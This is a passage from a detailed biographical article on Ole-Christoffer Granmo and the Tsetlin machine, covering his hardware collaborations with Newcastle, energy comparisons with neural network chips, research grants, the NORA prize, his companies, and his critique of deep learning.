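- Sondre Glimsdal, a co-author of the convolutional Tsetlin machine, combines a part-time post at Agder with a job in industry.

Vladimir Zadorozhny is a professor at the University of Pittsburgh with an adjunct post at Agder. He studies how to combine data from many sources, for example to judge how reliable biomedical data are.

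### The Newcastle partnership

CAIR's work with Newcastle University has produced working chips. Yakovlev heads Newcastle's Microsystems Group and is also listed on CAIR's staff page. His main colleagues in this work have been Rishad Shafik, a professor of electronic systems, and Adrian Wheeldon, who later moved to the chip company Literal Labs. In his February 2019 talk, Yakovlev asked how little power, time and data a device could use and still learn. He proposed Tsetlin automata as the building block because each is simple and can learn without central control.

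The argument that the chip saves energy rests on its simpler arithmetic. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products in each layer, which requires many circuits that use a lot of power, whereas a clause needs only AND gates. For each literal, the chip stores one bit that records whether the clause includes it. If the literal is excluded, the circuit replaces it with a 1, which cannot change the result of an AND. The chip then adds up the votes. After training, it can also switch off the random number generators and the circuits that update the automata.

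*Learning automata based energy-efficient AI hardware design for IoT applications* (Wheeldon, Shafik and colleagues, 2020), which Granmo co-authored, presented the first such chip. The chip sorted iris flowers into three species from 16 yes-or-no inputs, using 30.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per flower. The team converted this into 62.7 trillion operations per joule, compared with 25.2, 48.2 and 88.5 trillion for three neural network designs. The chip was 2.5 times as efficient as the least efficient of these designs, but less efficient than the best.

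This comparison is loose. An operation is a step of AND logic for the Tsetlin machine but a set of multiplications and additions for the neural networks, so equal counts do not mean equal work. The team also calculated the energy from the chip's design rather than measuring it on a finished chip. The reported accuracy of 97.0 percent is for a version with 100 clauses per class, but the energy figure is for one with 20, which was more than 92 percent accurate.

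Training also takes power to generate the random numbers that Type I feedback depends on. *A Novel Multi-Step Finite-State Automaton for Arbitrarily Deterministic Tsetlin Machine Learning* (Abeyrathna, Shafik and colleagues, 2020) describes automata that move by fixed rules, with a coin flip only at every d-th update. On a task of predicting which way a balance scale tips, accuracy was 98.0 percent whether the coin flip came at every update or every 100th, but fell to 79.3 percent when it came at every 5,000th. On larger data sets, the method saved up to 11 milliwatts. Granmo and Goodwin were among the paper's seven authors.

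The best evidence for low energy use is a later chip, which Tunheim, Zheng, Jiao, Shafik, Yakovlev and Granmo (2025) describe in *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator*. The chip classifies images of 28 by 28 pixels using the convolutional method and a 128-clause model trained beforehand in software. In each clock cycle, all 128 clauses check one of the image's 361 patches. The model takes up about 90 percent of the chip's memory cells but does not change during classification, so the designers stop the clock that drives those cells.

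The team measured 8.6 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per image, at 60,300 images a second. An earlier version, which ran on a reprogrammable chip and could also be trained, used about 1,500 times as much energy per image. The table compares the new chip with manufactured neural network chips on the MNIST digits. A spiking network sends signals in brief pulses, and a ternary network limits its values to −1, 0 and 1. The process size, in nanometres, indicates how fine the manufacturing technology is, and a smaller size usually saves energy.

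| Chip | Process | Accuracy | Images per second | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine, digital | 65 nm | 97.4% | 60,300 | 8.6 nJ |
| Convolutional neural network, analogue | 28 nm | 97.9% | 3,508 | 3.3 nJ |
| Spiking neural network, mixed analogue and digital | 65 nm | 95.4% | 40,000 | 12.9 nJ |
| Ternary neural network, mixed analogue and digital | 40 nm | 97.1% | 549 | 180 nJ |

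The Tsetlin chip used the second-least energy, after an analogue chip that was slightly more accurate but much slower. Part of the energy gap comes from the analogue chip's finer manufacturing process. Tunheim and colleagues estimate that a 28-nanometre version of their chip, with at most ten literals per clause, would need 4.3 nanojoules. A digital design also has practical advantages, since changes in temperature or supply voltage can make analogue circuits less accurate.

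The 8.6 nanojoules cover only the core of the chip. The connections to the test board used another 0.76 milliwatts, more than the core's 0.52, and including them raises the figure to about 21 nanojoules. The team argues that a commercial product would avoid most of this extra power use because the circuit would be part of a larger chip. The measurement also excludes the energy needed to convert the test images into bits, which was done beforehand. For colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the team only estimates that the chip would reach 79 percent accuracy at 0.9 microjoules per image, while comparable neural network chips reach 86 percent or more.

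Newcastle also develops Tsetlin hardware without Agder. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (Qin, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Pragmatic Semiconductor to put the method on bendable chips, which could suit wearable health monitors. One version recognised 8-by-8-pixel digits with 98.5 percent accuracy using 6,800 logic gates, and a smaller one reached 93 percent using 1,420 gates.

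British and Norwegian public money supports the partnership. In October 2023 Yakovlev announced a joint grant in Newcastle University's *A new EPSRC grant in the field of Async Circuits*. The grant funds ESTEEM, a project on machine-learning hardware that runs without a central clock. Granmo is a co-investigator on ESTEEM and on SONNETS, another British-funded project, which studies hardware that becomes active only when something happens.

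### Norwegian research projects

Granmo has been principal investigator of two large Research Council projects on the Tsetlin machine. The first received 14.6 million kroner. Its goals, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Logic-based Artificial Intelligence Everywhere*, were to scale up the hardware, make the method work for reinforcement learning, and let it learn from data without labels. The project led to chip designs that process data inside the memory, which avoids moving it back and forth. It also produced the first Tsetlin machine autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its own input and so needs no labels.

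According to the project description, Tsetlin hardware can use up to 1,000 times less energy than neural networks. The chip comparisons above show much smaller differences. On MNIST, the 2025 chip used 21 times less energy than one neural network chip and 2.6 times more than another.

The second project, CaReLearner, deals with cause and effect. A program that only finds correlations may find that patients who get a certain drug die more often, but it cannot determine whether the drug harms them or whether doctors give it to the sickest. CaReLearner uses Tsetlin machines to learn causal rules of the form "if A and B, then C" and to reason about probabilities with those rules. According to the Research Council of Norway, the project aims to match or beat the accuracy of deep learning with a hundredth of the energy and a tenth of the memory.

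The Research Council gave the project 12 million kroner for the period from autumn 2022 to October 2026, enough for two doctoral fellows and a postdoctoral researcher. In the University of Agder's *24 million to research projects at UiA*, Granmo described plans to test the method on hospital records of patients with blood poisoning, to see whether the machine could reconstruct diagnoses from past data and predict whether a treatment would work.

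A third project, SecureIoTM, has 15 million kroner from the council to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Its partners are Newcastle and the local hospital trust. CAIR's project list gives Granmo as principal investigator, but a fuller version of CAIR's staff page lists Andersen as the project's leader. Both men co-wrote *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (Jaiswal, Andersen and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to networks of medical devices.

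### Students, the symposium and NORA

CAIR's staff page credits Granmo with nine PhD graduates and more than 55 master's graduates. One of the PhD graduates, Andersen, did his doctorate on reinforcement learning. The University of Agder's *NOK 15 million to develop cyber security using AI* names Granmo and Goodwin as his supervisors. Andersen stayed on as an associate professor. He advises the local hospital on AI and now supervises seven doctoral candidates. Agder also produces doctorates on learning automata in which Granmo has no visible part. Jiao and Oommen co-authored all ten papers in Omslandseter's thesis, *On the Theory and Applications of Hierarchical Learning Automata and Object Migration Automata* (2023), and Granmo co-authored none of them.

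Grimstad hosted the first International Symposium on the Tsetlin Machine on 20 and 21 June 2022. Its proceedings, IEEE's *2022 International Symposium on the Tsetlin Machine (ISTM 2022)*, contain 14 papers on subjects including legal contracts, financial markets, drones and chip design. Granmo co-wrote five of them. The authors worked in Norway, Britain, China, India, Switzerland and Spain, but twelve papers had at least one author from Agder or Newcastle, and the other two each had an author who is also on CAIR's staff page. Further symposia followed in 2023 and 2024.

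Granmo also helped found NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium, in October 2018. CAIR calls him a co-founder, and according to the university's timeline, the centre played a leading part in setting up the network. Seven institutions founded NORA together: the universities of Agder, Bergen, Oslo and Tromsø, OsloMet, the Norwegian University of Life Sciences and the Simula laboratory. A group photograph published by the University of Bergen shows one representative of each, including Granmo for Agder.

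## Honours, companies, public positions and present role

Granmo received his best-known honour, a prize for the Tsetlin machine, from NORA on 9 June 2022 at its annual conference in Stavanger. He had helped found the network four years earlier. Accounts differ on whether the prize was for him or for his 2018 paper. The University of Agder announced that he was the "researcher of the decade" in artificial intelligence, and his CAIR profile also has "researcher". The biography on his own website is nearly identical to the profile but has "AI research paper of the decade".

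The prize was most likely for the paper, because NORA's next two "of the decade" prizes went to publications. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and two co-authors won in 2023, according to CAIDA's *Dr. Jeff Clune Awarded 2 Test of Time Awards* (2023). UBC Computer Science's *NORA Award* gives the prize's title as "outstanding publication of the decade". The 2024 prize went to a 2016 paper by Marija Slavkovik of Bergen and three co-authors on formally verifying the ethical choices of autonomous systems. The jury praised it as pioneering and noted its 238 citations, according to the University of Bergen's *Awarded for the AI research article of the decade*.

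NORA also gives prizes to individuals, but for broader achievements. The University of Oslo reported that NORA honoured the statistician Arnoldo Frigessi for his publications, research centres and education of students. Granmo's deputy, Morten Goodwin, received a 2023 award for his contributions to the AI community, education and outreach. Anne Håkansson of the conference's programme committee cited only Granmo's research on the Tsetlin machine as the reason for his award.

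The award had a new winner in each of three successive years, so "of the decade" can only mean an outstanding publication from roughly the previous ten years. A photo caption in Science Norway makes the stronger claim that Granmo's invention is the decade's most important Norwegian study in the field.

The Tsetlin machine is also on permanent display at the Norwegian Museum of Science and Technology in Oslo, in I/O, an exhibition on telecommunications and computing. Crown Prince Haakon opened the exhibition on 7 April, according to the University of Agder's undated *Artificial intelligence from UiA at technology exhibition*. The year was probably 2022 or earlier, since the university's announcement of the NORA prize repeats part of the museum's description almost word for word. The oldest of the 350 objects is a telegraph machine from 1908, and the newest is a computer chip that represents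 the Tsetlin machine.

Granmo's biographies credit him with more than 180 refereed papers and eight paper awards, but do not name the awards. One identifiable award is the prize for best student paper at the 2024 Tsetlin machine symposium, which he shared with Ylva Grønningsæter and Halvor S. Smørvik. According to Literal Labs' *Best Tsetlin Machine student paper research at ISTM 2024* (2024), their toolbox for classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs gave the best results yet for Tsetlin machines, whose accuracy had risen from about 61 percent in 2020 to 75.1 percent in 2023. Literal Labs, a company in which Granmo has a role, sponsored the prize.

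### Companies

Granmo and the entrepreneur Svein Olaf Olsen founded Anzyz Technologies, Granmo's first known company, in Grimstad in 2014, four years before the Tsetlin machine appeared. They founded it to sell software that analyses text. In a company brochure, Granmo said he wanted to bring his inventions "into the hands of professionals such as doctors and lawyers".

The company's main algorithm, Corpus Cube Linguistics, grew out of Granmo's research at Agder, according to the start-up directory The Hub. It learns from a body of text how words are used, without people labelling examples first. This is useful for medical notes, where staff write the same thing in many ways. In their presentation *Kan KI oppdage feilernæring og demens på tidlige stadier*, Baade and Egeland (2025) illustrate this with the phrase "The patient reacted to Penicillin" and the misspellings "Penicilin" and "Penecillin".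 A search for only the correct spelling would miss an allergic patient if a nurse had misspelled the drug's name.

The Hub describes the product as a mix of supervised, unsupervised and manual rule-based learning. In 2023, Granmo and colleagues at the local hospital published a paper on combining the same three approaches to find patients' allergies in health records.

Anzyz was formed on 19 November 2014 and is still operating, with Olsen as chairman, according to the company profile *ANZYZ TECHNOLOGIES AS*. The Hub's undated entry lists at most ten employees. By June 2025 the company was also offering Tsetlin machine technology. At the time, Trond Baade, its chief operating officer, and Christen Egeland, an adviser to Kristiansand municipality, were presenting a project on whether AI could detect malnutrition and dementia early in people who receive care at home.

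Granmo's biographies name him as a co-founder of Tsense Intelligent Healthcare but do not give its founding date, describe its products or indicate whether it still operates.

The third company, Literal Labs, is based in Newcastle and was previously called Mignon Technologies. Literal Labs' *Professor Ole-Christoffer Granmo* lists him as chair of its technical steering committee. The profile gives no starting date, but the file name of his portrait includes the year 2026, so he probably still holds the role. By February 2024, Noel Hurley and Jem Davies, both former executives of the chip designer Arm, had joined the company, Hurley as chief executive and Davies as a non-executive director. Literal Labs' *Harnessing Arm's Legacy to Forge AI Innovation* (2024) presents Tsetlin machines as the company's energy-saving alternative to neural networks.

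Mignon AI, the company's former name, is also the name of a chip. Its Newcastle developers told Science Norway that the chip used 10,000 times less energy than "today's smart chips" and was 1,000 times faster. Those figures far exceed the published measurements of Tsetlin chips, and they are hard to check without a named rival chip and task.

Literal Labs is still active and now works on neural networks too. In March 2026 it appointed a new chairman, the software executive Jim Darragh, and still described itself as a pioneer of logic-based AI in Literal Labs' *Jim Darragh appointed as Non-Executive Chairman* (2026). On 1 December 2026 it released Whittle 9B, a compressed version of a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Whittle limits each of the network's weights to −1, 0 or 1. Three possible values need only about 1.6 bits of memory, against 16 bits for an ordinary weight, so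 nine billion weights fit into roughly 2 gigabytes instead of 18. Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026) gives the company's own test results:

| | Alibaba's original model | Whittle 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 18.4 GB | 2 GB |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per joule | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Tokens per second | 104 | 748 |

Whittle keeps 97 percent of the original model's performance, according to the company. That comparison is with the full-precision model, but many users already run compressed language models. A version of the original with 4 bits per weight would need about 4.5 gigabytes, so Whittle's memory saving over that version would be closer to twofold than ninefold.

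These roles complicate Granmo's remark, on receiving the NORA prize in June 2022, that the award meant a great deal to those who wanted to promote "a non-commercial, green and democratic alternative" to the big technology companies. He had co-founded Anzyz more than seven years earlier. The method itself is non-commercial, since he has released the original code under an open licence and put his introductory book online for free, but Anzyz and Literal Labs both sell technology that draws on his research.

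### The case against neural networks

In interviews Granmo has made several criticisms of neural networks, including that nobody can understand how they reach their answers. Training adjusts millions of numbers, and what the network has learned is spread across all of them. Granmo told Science Norway that everything in a neural network is connected in "a huge lump" that is hard to split up. He argued that the automata in a Tsetlin machine work independently, but this is only partly true, because the voting target ties their feedback to the votes of all the clauses.

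Another criticism is that neural networks learn correlations instead of causes. Science Norway gives the example of a network trained on many photographs of birds in trees, which learns to treat green as part of a bird. In the museum article, Granmo called deep learning "parrot technology" because a parrot can imitate speech without understanding it. If the exhibition opened by April 2022, he made the comparison before ChatGPT was released. Language models have since become far more capable.

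A standard Tsetlin machine could make the same mistake about birds. With a specificity of s = 10, a literal tends to stay if its clause still matches more than 10 percent of the class's examples. A clause that requires a beak and a green background might match 70 percent of the bird photographs, so "green" would easily stay. The Tsetlin machine's advantage is that a person can see the mistake by reading the clause. Granmo treats the problem as unsolved in his research. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on protecting text classification from such misleading correlations, and the CaReLearner project set out to add causal reasoning to Tsetlin machines.

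Granmo also argues that neural networks work badly for some people because they amplify whatever is most common in their training data. He told Science Norway that AI now interprets health data from white men very well but overlooks other groups, and he called this "a democratic issue".

Changing the learning method does not remove this problem either. If 5 percent of the patients with a disease have different symptoms from the rest, a clause that matches only those patients falls below the 10 percent limit set by s = 10, so the machine tends to loosen the clause until it matches more people. With s = 40, the limit is 2.5 percent and the machine can keep the clause. The voting target also helps, because it leaves some clauses free to learn the rarer cases. The result depends on both the settings and the data, and no setting can make up for patients who are missing from the data.

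He also dislikes that large companies are developing neural networks, an expensive, resource-intensive technology that only they own, and he wants the Tsetlin machine to be a free counterweight. The Tsetlin machine has been faster or used fewer resources in some tests, but the stronger neural networks were more accurate on the image and text tasks described earlier. The museum article therefore goes too far in supporting him when it says that researchers around the world have confirmed that the Tsetlin machine is faster, simpler and more precise than deep learning.

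Robert Jenssen, the machine learning professor quoted earlier, answered some of these criticisms in the same Science Norway article. He did not rule out that an entirely new approach could work, but he argued for improving neural networks. He pointed out that researchers can calculate what a network gives priority to. He also said that training uses most of the energy, much of it to process enormous amounts of data. To save energy, he proposed that doctors and other experts supply some of their knowledge directly, so that the network needs fewer examples. Visual Intelligence, the research centre he leads, has done this with mammography by building knowledge of what a breast looks like into an AI that detects possible cancer.

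Jenssen gave no figures for the saving, and his proposal mainly saves on training. For a system that millions of people use every day, the energy needed to run it also matters, and the Tsetlin chips save most there. However, Jenssen's approach can build on methods that already perform well. Granmo conceded this advantage when he estimated that his own field had 20 to 30 years of research to catch up on, because thousands of researchers had worked on neural networks.

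In both interviews he worries about present-day harms and the power of large companies. He does not discuss the danger of humans losing control of AI or call for particular laws. The only mention of superintelligence in his biographies is that the idea fascinated him before he took his master's degree.

Some of his research deals more directly with the social effects of AI. His older university profile lists several papers on limiting misinformation on social media, written with Ahmed Abouzeid, Goodwin and others between 2021 and 2024. It also lists *Towards artificial virtuous agents* (2022), a machine ethics paper he co-wrote with Ajay Vishwanath and three others.

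### Posts and research in late 2026

Granmo remains director of CAIR and professor at Agder, according to the centre's staff page, which is recent enough to include a colleague's project for 2026 to 2034. His 2026 publications include the graph version of the Tsetlin machine, the torchtsetlin library and the work on detecting attacks on medical devices. The grant period for CaReLearner ended in October.

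Granmo set out his longer-term plans in the abstract of a talk, *The Tsetlin Machine – From Arithmetic- to Logic-based AI*. He wants to combine three things, all built on Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

The first is recursion, which lets a rule refer to its own conclusion. For example, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. This short rule covers any number of generations, whereas an ordinary Tsetlin machine clause can only check a fixed list of inputs. Granmo argues that with recursion, such rules could model anything a computer can compute. The other two are learning causal rules from data and reasoning with probabilities across many of them, and both are also goals of CaReLearner. Granmo acknowledges in the abstract that researchers in logic, causal inference and deep learning have struggled for decades to learn causal models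 at scale.
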